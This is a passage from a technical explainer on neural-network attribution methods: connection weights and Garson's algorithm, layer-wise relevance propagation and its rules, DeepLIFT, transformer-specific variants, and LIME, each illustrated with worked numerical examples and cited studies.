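Plain connection weights have the same ambiguity, which is easy to miss. *Predicting age at onset of type 1 diabetes in children* (2022) found a connection weight close to zero for a family history of the disease and concluded that it had no substantial importance for the age of onset. That may be correct, but the connection weight alone cannot show it, because large products of opposite sign may have cancelled. The individual products would at least show whether they had.

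A better check is to calculate the slope separately for each case and look at the whole spread of slopes. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) provides software that does this with partial derivatives, the slopes of the output with respect to each input. This requires data as well as weights. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen, 2007) proposes randomizing the inputs one after another to find each one's relative contribution, which also requires data.

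### Input scales

Suppose x₁ is a distance in kilometres and someone converts it to metres. The input values become 1,000 times larger, so the network needs a weight 1,000 times smaller to make the same predictions. The connection weight of x₁ falls from 2 to 0.002. In the version of Garson's algorithm where the output weight cancels, its share falls from 25% to about 0.05%. *Opportunities and challenges in interpretable deep learning for drug sensitivity prediction* (2022) lists differences in scale among the reasons weights can mislead, along with cancelling signs and large weights on connections that are rarely active.

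The usual remedy is to standardize the inputs before training. For a network trained on raw inputs, multiplying each connection weight by the feature's standard deviation has the same effect. The result describes the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in each feature, which is a fairer comparison than a one-metre change in one feature against a one-degree change in another.

### Retrained networks

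Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same data can have different weights and still make similar predictions. Their connection weights may not agree even on the sign of an effect. Consider this network, which has biases and a third hidden unit:

f = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 100) + 2 ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₂ + x₃) − 200

For A it gives 204 + 0 + 3 − 200 = 7, and for B it gives 196 + 4 + 5 − 200 = 5. It agrees with the original network whenever x₂ is no more than 100 above x₁. But its connection weights are 0, 1 and 1, while the original's are 2, −1 and 1. x₁ appears to have lost its influence, and the weight for x₂ has changed sign.

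This network is contrived, but a similar problem can appear in practice. Kingston and colleagues generated a time series in which each value depended on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, with coefficients of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5, plus random noise. A network with only those three inputs and no hidden units had weights of about 0.32, −0.68 and −0.56, close to the true coefficients. Another network had 15 inputs and two hidden units. Its largest connection weights, about 3.5 each, were for the values 12 and 13 steps earlier, which were not used to generate the series. Yet the two networks had almost the same typical error, 0.544 for the smaller and 0.542 for the larger.

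Kingston and colleagues concluded that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship, and that its low error hid this. The network certainly used unnecessary inputs, but the connection weights probably exaggerate how much it relied on them. If its forecasts had moved by 3.5 for every unit of change in two irrelevant inputs, its errors would have been far larger. More likely, its hidden units were often in the flat part of their activation function, where even large weights have little effect on the output.

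Maier, Kingston and Lambert (2006) object that methods for interpreting weights generally ignore the uncertainty about which weights training will find. A simple precaution is to train several networks from different starting weights and report the range of each connection weight. Olden and Jackson's randomization test goes further by comparing the connection weights with those of networks trained on shuffled outcomes.

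### Several hidden layers

The connection-weight approach extends easily to deeper networks. For each route, multiply all the weights from the input to the output, and then add up the routes. In matrix form, with W₁, W₂ and so on for the weights of successive layers and u for the output weights, this is

C = W₁W₂…u

*Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* (2024) used this approach to estimate the importance of gene-activity measurements in a network that reconstructed blood pressure values. It listed the option of using several layers as an advantage over Garson's algorithm, which was designed for one hidden layer, although *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* (2020) extended it to two. The 2024 paper also noted that no method of measuring importance in neural networks is a gold standard.

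Inactive units are a bigger problem in deeper networks, because a route carries a signal only when every hidden unit along it is active. If each unit is active half the time, independently of the others, a route through three hidden layers carries a signal in only one case in eight, but the connection weights method still counts the product of the route's weights in full.

Some networks also have skip connections, which run directly from an input to the output. The R package adds the weights of these connections to the connection weights, but its documentation advises caution because the original method did not cover skip connections.

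The way software scales the results can also mislead. An R script on GitHub keeps the signs but rescales the sizes so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. This turns the example network's connection weights of 2, −1 and 1 into 1, 0 and 0, so two features that affect the output appear to have no importance.

### Current use

These methods remain in use, mostly for small networks in applied science. The R package NeuralNetTools (*Visualization and Analysis Tools for Neural Networks*, 2022) has 4,867 downloads a month, according to its download page. The 2025 study of carbohydrate solutions used Garson's algorithm to rank the inputs of a network that predicted properties such as water activity. The methods are appealing because the calculation takes seconds and requires no data.

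*A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols*, also from 2025, shows how much information Garson's algorithm can discard. The sensor produces a current peak for each of two similar chemicals, 2-nitrophenol and 4-nitrophenol, and a network estimates their concentrations from the two peaks. For the 2-nitrophenol estimate, Garson's algorithm gave the 2-nitrophenol peak more importance than the 4-nitrophenol peak, as expected.

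In each of the first three hidden units of the 2-nitrophenol network, the product of the weights is positive for the 2-nitrophenol peak and negative for the 4-nitrophenol peak. This suggests that the network subtracts part of the 4-nitrophenol signal to correct for interference between the two chemicals, though only the slopes on real measurements could confirm it. Garson's percentages ignore the signs of the weights, so they would be the same if the network added the two signals.

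## Propagating relevance backwards with LRP

Like the connection-weight approach, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the network's weights, but it also uses each unit's activation for the input being explained. Bach and colleagues developed it mainly to show which pixels of an image led a classifier to its decision.

### Dividing the output layer by layer

LRP begins with an ordinary forward pass, which gives the output of every unit. Then it works backwards. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to the prediction, and each unit's relevance goes to the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its total. Write aᵢ for the output of unit i and wᵢⱼ for its weight into unit j. Its contribution is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and zⱼ is the total at unit j. The basic rule is then

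Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

A unit that feeds several others gets a share of each one's relevance, and its own relevance is the sum of these shares. The relevances of the inputs are the attributions.

For input A, the output is 7. The unit h₁ contributed 2 × 2 = 4 and h₂ contributed 1 × 3 = 3, so these are their relevances. The next step divides them among the inputs:

| Feature | From h₁ (relevance 4) | From h₂ (relevance 3) | Attribution |
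|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3/2 × 4 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
| x₂ | −1/2 × 4 = −2 | 1/3 × 3 = 1 | −1 |
| x₃ | 0 | 2/3 × 3 = 2 | 2 |

The relevances have the same sum, 7, in every layer, a property called conservation. The attributions are also complete for a baseline of zeros. Higgs and colleagues class LRP as a method with an implicit baseline because users never choose it.

At B, h₁ is off and gets no relevance. All 5 units of relevance go to h₂, which passes 3 to x₂ and 2 to x₃, so the attributions are 0, 3 and 2. This is much better than the connection weights, which implied an output of 1. But LRP only divides up the contributions of the active units. Setting x₂ to zero at B would turn h₁ on, and the output would fall from 5 to 4, not to 2. The attribution of 3 doesn't account for x₂ also keeping h₁ off.

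Conservation alone doesn't determine how relevance is divided. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, and accept any rule that satisfies them. So "we used LRP" doesn't fully describe a method, and Sarpong and Commey list the conservation rule among the choices a study should report.

### Epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta

The basic rule divides by zⱼ, so it can assign very large relevances when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose x₂ in input A were 2.99 instead of 1. The total at h₁ would be 0.01, and h₁ would add only 0.02 to the output, but the basic rule would pass 6 from h₁ to x₁ and −5.98 to x₂. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) tested the basic rule on a small network that recognised handwritten digits on an uneven grey background, and on VGG16, a much deeper image classifier. In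 both cases the pixels with the most relevance poorly indicated what the network had recognised, which they attribute to such small denominators.

The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

With ε = 0.25 in both layers, the 6 and −5.98 shrink to about 0.22 and −0.22. But some relevance disappears at every step, and a large ε can absorb nearly all of it.

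The gamma rule reduces noise by favouring positive contributions. It replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, positive weights count double. This makes sense when a layer's inputs are positive, as they are after a ReLU. If an input is negative, a positive weight produces a negative contribution, and the rule amplifies that instead.

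The alpha-beta rule handles the two signs separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

Here zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions to unit j, and zⱼ⁻ is the sum of the negative ones. With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative contributions drop out.

These are the results for input A:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −1 | 2 | 7 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
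| Gamma, γ = 1 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 7 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Three of the four rules conserve the full 7, but they don't all show x₂ moving the output in the same direction. Under the gamma rule, x₂'s attribution is negative for any γ below 2/3 and positive for any γ above it. In a case like this, the sign depends on the user's setting, and a reader can't tell this from the final numbers alone.

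Setting each feature to zero, one at a time, lowers the output by 4, −1 and 2. By this measure, the basic rule overstates the relevance of x₁ but gives x₂ the correct sign. The alpha-beta rule gives the correct value for x₁ but the wrong sign for x₂.

Bach and colleagues also used α = 2 and β = −1, which keeps negative evidence. At h₁ this divides the relevance of 4 into 8 for x₁ and −4 for x₂. But h₂ has no negative contributions, so the second fraction is 0/0, and counting it as zero turns a relevance of 3 into 6. The condition α + β = 1 therefore guarantees conservation only at units that have contributions of both signs.

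### Gradient times input, and the effect of biases

Gradient times input is a simpler way to get the basic rule's numbers. At A, multiplying the slopes 2, −1 and 1 by the inputs gives 6, −1 and 2. At B, it gives 0, 3 and 2. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the two methods always agree if every activation function is a ReLU and the basic rule applies throughout. An active ReLU outputs exactly its total, so the division by zⱼ cancels and only the weights along the active routes remain.

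For such networks, the basic rule is a longer way to compute gradients and has the same weaknesses. LRP is a distinct method only when it uses its other rules.

Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence for ReLU networks without biases, which is stricter than necessary. The proof by Ancona and colleagues allows biases, provided that they count towards the total zⱼ, and so does *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). But biases can break completeness. Suppose h₁ has a bias of −1, so that h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1). At A, h₁ is now 1 and the output is 5. The basic rule still gives 6, −1 and 2, which sum to 7 because the remaining −2 belongs to the bias.

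Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing the bias's share among the inputs if necessary. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, mention that option and also that of excluding the bias from the calculation. The choice affects the example more than one might expect:

| Treatment of the bias | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own share | 6 | −1 | 2 | 7 |
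| Share divided equally between x₁ and x₂ | 5 | −2 | 2 | 5 |
| Excluded from the total | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Activation functions that don't output zero for a total of zero cause a different problem. The sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, outputs 0.5 at zero, so a unit with a total of 0.01 has an output about 50 times its total, and LRP multiplies the relevance of its inputs accordingly. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful attributions for networks with these functions, because a few features got nearly all the relevance.

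### DeepLIFT: an explicit baseline

DeepLIFT is a close relative of LRP in which the user chooses the baseline. It runs the network twice, once on the input and once on the baseline, and divides up the difference between the two outputs. In its standard form, the Rescale rule, each share depends on how much a contribution changed:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ − z′ᵢⱼ) / (zⱼ − z′ⱼ) × Rⱼ

The primes mark values from the baseline run. To explain A against B, DeepLIFT divides the difference in output, 7 − 5 = 2, among the inputs. The rise in h₁ from 0 to 2 added 4 to the output, and the fall in h₂ from 5 to 3 subtracted 2. The total at h₁ rose by 4, half because x₁ was higher and half because x₂ was lower, so x₁ and x₂ each get 2. The fall in h₂ came entirely from x₂, so x₂ also gets −2. The attributions are 2, 0 and 0. The comparison includes the effect of turning h₁ on, even though h₁ is off at B.

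Biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel when DeepLIFT subtracts one from the other. For the network with a bias of −1 and a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT gives attributions of 3, 0 and 2, which correctly sum to 5. If a network has no biases and its activation functions are zero at zero, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline is the same as the basic LRP rule.

Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT, which Deep SHAP builds on, as a fast and usually good approximation to integrated gradients. It can fail when a network multiplies signals together. For ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂), for example, its attributions do not sum to the difference in output. Many recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, contain such products.

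### The same function with different attributions

An attribution method has *implementation invariance* if it always gives the same attributions to networks that compute the same function. Unlike the modified rules, the basic rule has this property in ReLU networks if the totals include the biases, because networks that compute the same function have the same gradients.

The contrived network from the discussion of retraining shows how far apart the results can be:

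f = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 100) + 2 ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₂ + x₃) − 200

Near A, this network computes the same function as the original, and the basic rule again gives relevances of 6, −1 and 2. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1, β = 0 and the biases excluded gives 4, 1 and 2 for the original network, but 6.90, 0.03 and 0.07 for this one. The first hidden unit here outputs 102, most of which the final −200 cancels. The alpha-beta rule doesn't account for that cancellation, so nearly all the relevance goes through the first unit to x₁.

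Multiplication causes the same problem. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the product x₁x₂x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4. A common rule splits relevance equally between two multiplied factors. Under this rule, the 24 divides into 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, but into 12, 6 and 6 if it computes x₁(x₂x₃). Setting any one of the three inputs to zero removes the whole 24, so there is no reason to favour x₁ or x₃.

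Defenders of LRP reply that its flexibility is useful. Slopes become very noisy in deep networks, and a rule suited to each layer can suppress the noise. According to Nyiri and Gibaru, people working with images usually apply the gamma rule near the input, where a heatmap should be smooth, and gamma or epsilon in higher layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP to networks that classify tissue images. It uses the epsilon rule with ε = 1 for the final, fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below it, which scan the image for local patterns. Achtibat and colleagues use gamma only for image transformers, because they saw no noise in language models.

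Nyiri and Gibaru object that users must tune the settings and mix the rules for each dataset. Their alternative avoids division by small totals and has no settings, but it conserves relevance only up to a multiplying factor.

The defence is convincing only if the rules are chosen on grounds other than how the heatmap looks, since a smoother heatmap may be more plausible without being more faithful. Rules are better justified if they were chosen because their attributions predict what happens when features change, or because they recover known physics. It also helps to fix the rules before looking at the cases of interest, because someone who tries several can probably find one that gives x₂ the expected sign.

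### Attention and normalization layers

The standard LRP rules don't fit some operations in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attention layer computes each token's new representation as a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each token. The weights, A, come from a softmax over scores, which are products of two other sets of vectors, the queries and keys. The layer's output is A × V, where V contains the values. Both A and V depend on the input, so neither can serve as the fixed weight wᵢⱼ.

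Normalization is another obstacle. A LayerNorm layer subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. Inputs of 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the outputs are 1 and −1. Any other pair in which the first number is larger, such as 30 and 10, produces the same outputs. All the slopes are therefore zero, and gradient times input gives no relevance to either input.

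*XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposed treating the standard deviation and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, the first output is ½ × 3 − ½ × 1, so the inputs get 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the output of 1. With the attention weights fixed, all the relevance goes through the values. This method is easy to program, but it doesn't explain why the network attended to one token rather than another. For example, if a network finds the right name in a sentence by matching a query to a key, the explanation omits the matching.

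Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to include that step. It uses the epsilon rule for most linear layers and passes relevance unchanged through activation functions. In a matrix product, each factor gets half. For the softmax, with scores xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, the rule is

Rᵢ = xᵢ × (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

where R′ is the relevance arriving from above. Suppose there are two scores, 2 and 0, so that the softmax outputs are 0.88 and 0.12, and the first output has a relevance of 1. The first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88), or about 0.24, and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to a hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax gives equal weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output isn't due to the scores. They tested AttnLRP on language models including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral and on image transformers, where it was more faithful than the alternatives.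 It costs about as much as one backward pass.

You and colleagues question whether the softmax step helps. They compared relevance scores with leave-one-out, the change in the output when a single token is masked. For the language model BERT on short film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for the older approach with constant attention weights. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal at 0.25 and 0.26. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. One explanation they offer is that when several scores are large but similar, small changes have little effect while removing a token has a large one, and a rule derived from slopes captures only the effect of small changes.

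However, the result depends on the test. You et al. also removed tokens in order of relevance, comparing the effect of starting with the most relevant to that of starting with the least relevant. By this measure, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on the short reviews and the older approach on the long ones. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard, because masking a word may create an off-manifold input and removing one of two redundant words may not change the output.

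You et al. also tested implementation invariance. They built two image classifiers with a simplified attention layer without softmax. The classifiers had the same weights and differed only in the order of the matrix multiplications, yet their AttnLRP attributions had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical attributions for both classifiers, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. So an implementation-invariant method doesn't necessarily agree with the effect of removing an input. They suggest treating a whole attention block as one unit, but did not test this.

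Other work has tried to make LRP more complete or easier to apply. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions for transformers ignored the positional encoding, which represents each token's position, and that this breaks conservation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for elementary operations instead of whole layers and follows the graph of operations that deep-learning software already records, so new architectures need no rules of their own. This should reduce programming work, but two networks that multiply in a different order would still have different graphs.

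Researchers also apply relevance rules to the internal components of language models. The standard activation patching method tests what a component does by replacing its activity on one prompt with its activity on another and measuring the change in the output. This takes a separate run for each component, so researchers often estimate the change from slopes. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the slopes with LRP coefficients and tested the estimates on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to work out who received an object. For the feedforward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains were smaller for attention layers, where the choice of rule is most disputed. These results are some of the best evidence that well-chosen rules can beat plain slopes, because the estimates can be checked directly by experiment,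 unlike most input attributions.

### LRP on a weather model

In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) applied LRP to the small version of Aurora, a global weather-forecasting transformer, using the Great Storm of 1987 as their case. They used the epsilon rule with ε = 0.25 for linear and convolutional layers and let relevance pass through LayerNorm unchanged. Where a skip connection rejoins the main path, they gave each branch half the relevance, whereas the basic rule would divide it in proportion to each branch's contribution.

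They also, unusually, started the propagation from the activity in the model's compressed internal representation over Europe rather than from a forecast value. The resulting maps therefore show which inputs shaped the model's representation of Europe, and not directly why it forecast a certain pressure or wind speed.

Relevance for temperature, wind and pressure concentrated around the head of the cyclone and its fronts. On 1 January 2020, the comparison date, it followed fixed geography such as the Scandinavian mountains. Kasteleyn and Lucic also found a link between surface winds and the upper troposphere, at about 150 hPa, and concluded that Aurora had learned some of the vertical structure of storms from data alone.

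In a test of the maps, masking the 1% of pixels in the North Atlantic sector with the highest relevance changed the pressure forecast for Europe more than masking random pixels did. The mean squared change was 3.31 times as large, which makes the root-mean-square change about 1.8 times as large.

This is evidence that the maps contain information about the model, but random pixels are a weak baseline. Most of them lie in calm areas far from the storm, so a forecaster who circled the cyclone might have done as well as LRP. Masking the pixels with the strongest winds would have been a stricter test. The check also provides little evidence about the vertical link, since it measured only the combined effect of the masked pixels. Kasteleyn and Lucic note that they studied only one storm.

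Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) goes beyond single cases by clustering the attribution maps of many inputs. A cluster can reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as recognising horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Delzer and Bender (2026) found in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut.

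## Fitting a local surrogate with LIME

LIME only needs to run the model on altered copies of the input, whereas LRP needs every weight in the network and a rule for every type of layer. The same LIME code can therefore explain a transformer, a random forest or a model whose owner keeps its internals private.

### The procedure

Ribeiro and colleagues set out these steps:

1. Choose features that a person can understand, and give each one an on-off switch.
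2. Set the switches at random many times, and turn each setting into an altered copy of the input.
3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy is closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the switches, using at most K features.
6. Read the coefficients of this surrogate as the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

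Σ π(z′) × [f(hₓ(z′)) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the copies. As before, z′ is a row of switches, and hₓ turns it into an input. The penalty Ω keeps the surrogate simple. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to infinity for surrogates with more than K features. They first pick K features with the lasso, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fit those K by least squares. A feature missing from the result may therefore have an effect that was too small for it to be selected.

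The function π, called the kernel, supplies the weights. Its usual form is

π = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the *kernel width*. A small width makes the weights fall quickly with distance, so only close copies count. Some versions of the formula have 2σ² in the denominator, so a width means little without the formula.

### Text, images and tables

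For text, each distinct word is a feature, and switching it off deletes it. For images, the features are usually superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) explains that the standard software replaces a switched-off patch with its average colour. A patch of nearly uniform colour then hardly changes, so its coefficient can be close to zero even if the network relies on it. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because no single patch accounts for the label.

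For tables, LIME instead divides each numerical column by default into four bins with equal numbers of cases (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). For each copy, it picks a bin at random in every column and then draws a value from that bin. A column's switch is on if the bin is the same as the original's, so a copy with every switch on can still differ from the original. The draws also ignore any dependence between columns, which can produce off-manifold inputs.

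### Input A with every mask

With three features there are only eight settings of the switches, or masks, so LIME can use all of them and needs no random draws. With zero for "off", the example network gives these outputs for input A:

| Features on | None | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁, x₂ | x₁, x₃ | x₂, x₃ | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

If all eight masks have equal weight, each coefficient is the average output with the feature on minus the average with it off. For x₂, both averages are 4, so its coefficient is 0. Turning x₂ on raises the output by 1 when x₁ is off and lowers it by 1 when x₁ is on, and the two effects cancel.

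A kernel breaks this tie. Suppose each removed feature multiplies a copy's weight by a factor r. Copies with x₁ on then count for more, so x₂'s coefficient becomes −(1 − r)/(1 + r), which is negative.

| Factor r | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Intercept | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.74 | 4.85 | −0.15 | 2 | 0.66 | 7.36 |
| 0.5 | 4.67 | −0.33 | 2 | 0.89 | 7.22 |
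| Close to 0 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The second row uses the default kernel width for data with three columns. According to the documentation of the Python package lime, this is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. A user who keeps this default would report that x₂ has almost no effect at A. A user with a very narrow kernel would report an effect of −1, and setting K to 2 would leave x₂ out of the explanation.

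None of these surrogates is fully complete, which would require an intercept of 0, the network's output for the baseline, and a prediction of 7 for the input. With equal weights, the three coefficients add up to 7, but the intercept is 0.5, so the surrogate predicts 7.5. With a very narrow kernel, the prediction is right, but the coefficients add up to only 5 and the intercept supplies the other 2. LIME minimizes the total error over all the copies, so the surrogate need not match the network exactly at the baseline or the input. One kernel guarantees completeness because it makes the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

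The coefficients add up to 7 under equal weights only because no joint effect in this network involves more than two features. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. When the shape was spread over p patches, each patch got a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). With two patches the coefficients sum to 1, which is correct, but with five they sum to about 0.3. Cutting an image into smaller patches can therefore make an object look less important, although the network hasn't changed.

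### How local is local?

For images, the package defaults to a width of 0.25 and a distance that depends only on the fraction of patches hidden. Under Garreau and Mardaoui's formula, a copy with half its patches hidden still gets about half the weight of the original. The software switches each patch on or off with equal probability, so in an image with 100 patches, nearly every copy has between 35 and 65 of them hidden. The surrogate therefore mostly describes how the network responds to images with about half their patches hidden, and it is doubtful that this should be called "local".

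Narrowing the kernel leaves less information for the fit, because distant copies then contribute almost nothing. With 20 features and r = 0.5, 5,000 random copies carry about as much information as 600 equally weighted ones. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths for tables, partly because their guarantee of convergence is poor for small ones. Large widths make the results more stable, but they move the surrogate further from the single case it is supposed to explain.

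The choice of kernel width also matters on real data. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest on the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 applicants and 20 features. They explained its predictions with two kernel widths, one half the other. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign, so a feature that counted against an applicant at one width could count in their favour at the other. Amoukou and Brunel note that nobody knows the true local importance in such cases, so the width cannot be tuned to match it.

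### Slopes and contributions

The meaning of a LIME coefficient depends on the surrogate's inputs. When the inputs are switches that turn features on or off, the coefficient is a contribution, which already accounts for the feature's value. Garreau and Mardaoui confirm this for linear image models. If LIME hides patches by making them black, a patch's coefficient converges to the sum of its pixel values, each multiplied by its weight in the model.

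Users can also turn off binning for tabular data and fit the surrogate to the raw input values. Each coefficient is then a slope, the change in output per unit of input. If the copies of A stay close enough to A to keep both hidden units on, the slopes are 2, −1 and 1. Multiplying each slope by its input gives contributions of 6, −1 and 2, the same as gradient times input.

The very narrow kernel in the table gave coefficients of 4, −1 and 2 instead. Distance is measured in switches, so even the nearest copies to A have one whole feature removed, however narrow the kernel is. Each coefficient is therefore the effect of removing one feature on its own. For x₁ that effect is 4 rather than 6, because h₁ switches off before x₁ reaches zero.

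Confusing the two meanings can reverse the ranking of two features. For a loan of $10,000, a slope of 0.001 per dollar gives a contribution of 10, which is larger than another feature's contribution of 2, even though the slope itself is much smaller than 2.

### What the coefficients converge to

As the number of copies grows, LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values, which theorists have derived. For a wide kernel, these values are simple differences between averages. In images, the coefficient is the average output with the patch visible minus the average with it hidden, as in the calculation for A with equal weights. In tables, it is the average output when the feature is in the same bin as the original minus the average when it is in any other bin. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a formula for text. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) applies this theory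 to a text model with attention, and five runs with the default settings came close to the predicted values.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME gives a feature the model never uses a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and that its explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Garreau and Mardaoui found that for sufficiently smooth image models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch.

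LIME can produce strange coefficients even when the model is linear. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) applied a slightly simplified version of tabular LIME to the model 10x₁ − 10x₂. The two slopes are the same size, but LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. Reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 made the coefficient of x₂ vanish. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of a coefficient.

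In the default version of LIME, the number of bins can bring a feature's coefficient close to zero even when a linear model uses that feature, but the kernel width cannot. The coefficient equals the model's slope for the feature multiplied by the difference between the feature's average in the bin containing the case being explained and its average in the other bins. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the case lies near the middle. With five bins, the case falls in the central bin. The feature averages 0 both in that bin and across the other four, so the coefficient is close to zero whatever the slope. With four bins, there is no central bin, so the two averages differ and the coefficient again reflects the slope.

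Binning also rules out completeness in general, because two cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from noise, even if the network's predictions for them differ. Two nearly identical cases on opposite sides of a bin boundary can also get quite different explanations.

The guarantee about unused features covers only those that the model ignores everywhere. Amoukou and Brunel tested a model that uses one pair of features when a switching variable is negative and another pair when it is positive. LIME gave credit to a feature from the pair that was not in use, which they consider a basic failure of a local method. The example network also has a locally unused feature at B, where h₁ is off and small changes in x₁ do not affect the output. With all eight masks and equal weights, LIME still gives x₁ a coefficient of 1, because x₁ matters in the copies where x₂ is missing. That coefficient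 is wrong as a description of how the network behaves around B. It is more defensible as a measure of what x₁ adds across different combinations of features, although calling that measure "local" is misleading.

### Different runs, different answers

With more than a few features, LIME has to sample the masks, so two runs on the same input can give different coefficients. Suppose one run on A draws the mask with every feature on and the three masks with a single feature on. An equally weighted fit gives coefficients of 5, 0 and 1. Another run that draws the other four masks gives 5, 0 and 3. Fitting all eight masks gives x₃ a coefficient of 2.

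Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise", but later measurements are less encouraging. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain the predictions of ResNet-50, a standard image network they had trained to sort scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. They repeated LIME on the same pages with different random copies and calculated the rank correlation between the resulting attributions. They also measured R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

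| Regions used as features | Rank correlation between runs | R² of surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift patches (the package's default) | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC patches | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Quickshift and SLIC group similar pixels into regions. With the default regions, a second run would often rank them in a substantially different order. The kernel and the penalty were not the package's defaults, so the exact figures may not hold in other studies. The main pattern probably does, because fitting a surrogate with more coefficients requires more perturbed copies of the image.

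Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a set of features. The 4 × 4 grid was the most stable, but one of its cells can combine a decisive word with a lot of empty paper. Many pages in this dataset carry an identification code that networks are known to use as a shortcut. With text boxes as features, the code was the most important region on 15 of the 60 pages that Telnoff and colleagues checked. With SLIC patches, it was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15. On the other 10 its average rank was about 39, lower than a reader would look.

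### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to use more copies. Halving the error takes four times as many, according to the bounds proved by Garreau and von Luxburg. Each copy requires another run of the network, which can take significant time if the model is large. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network.

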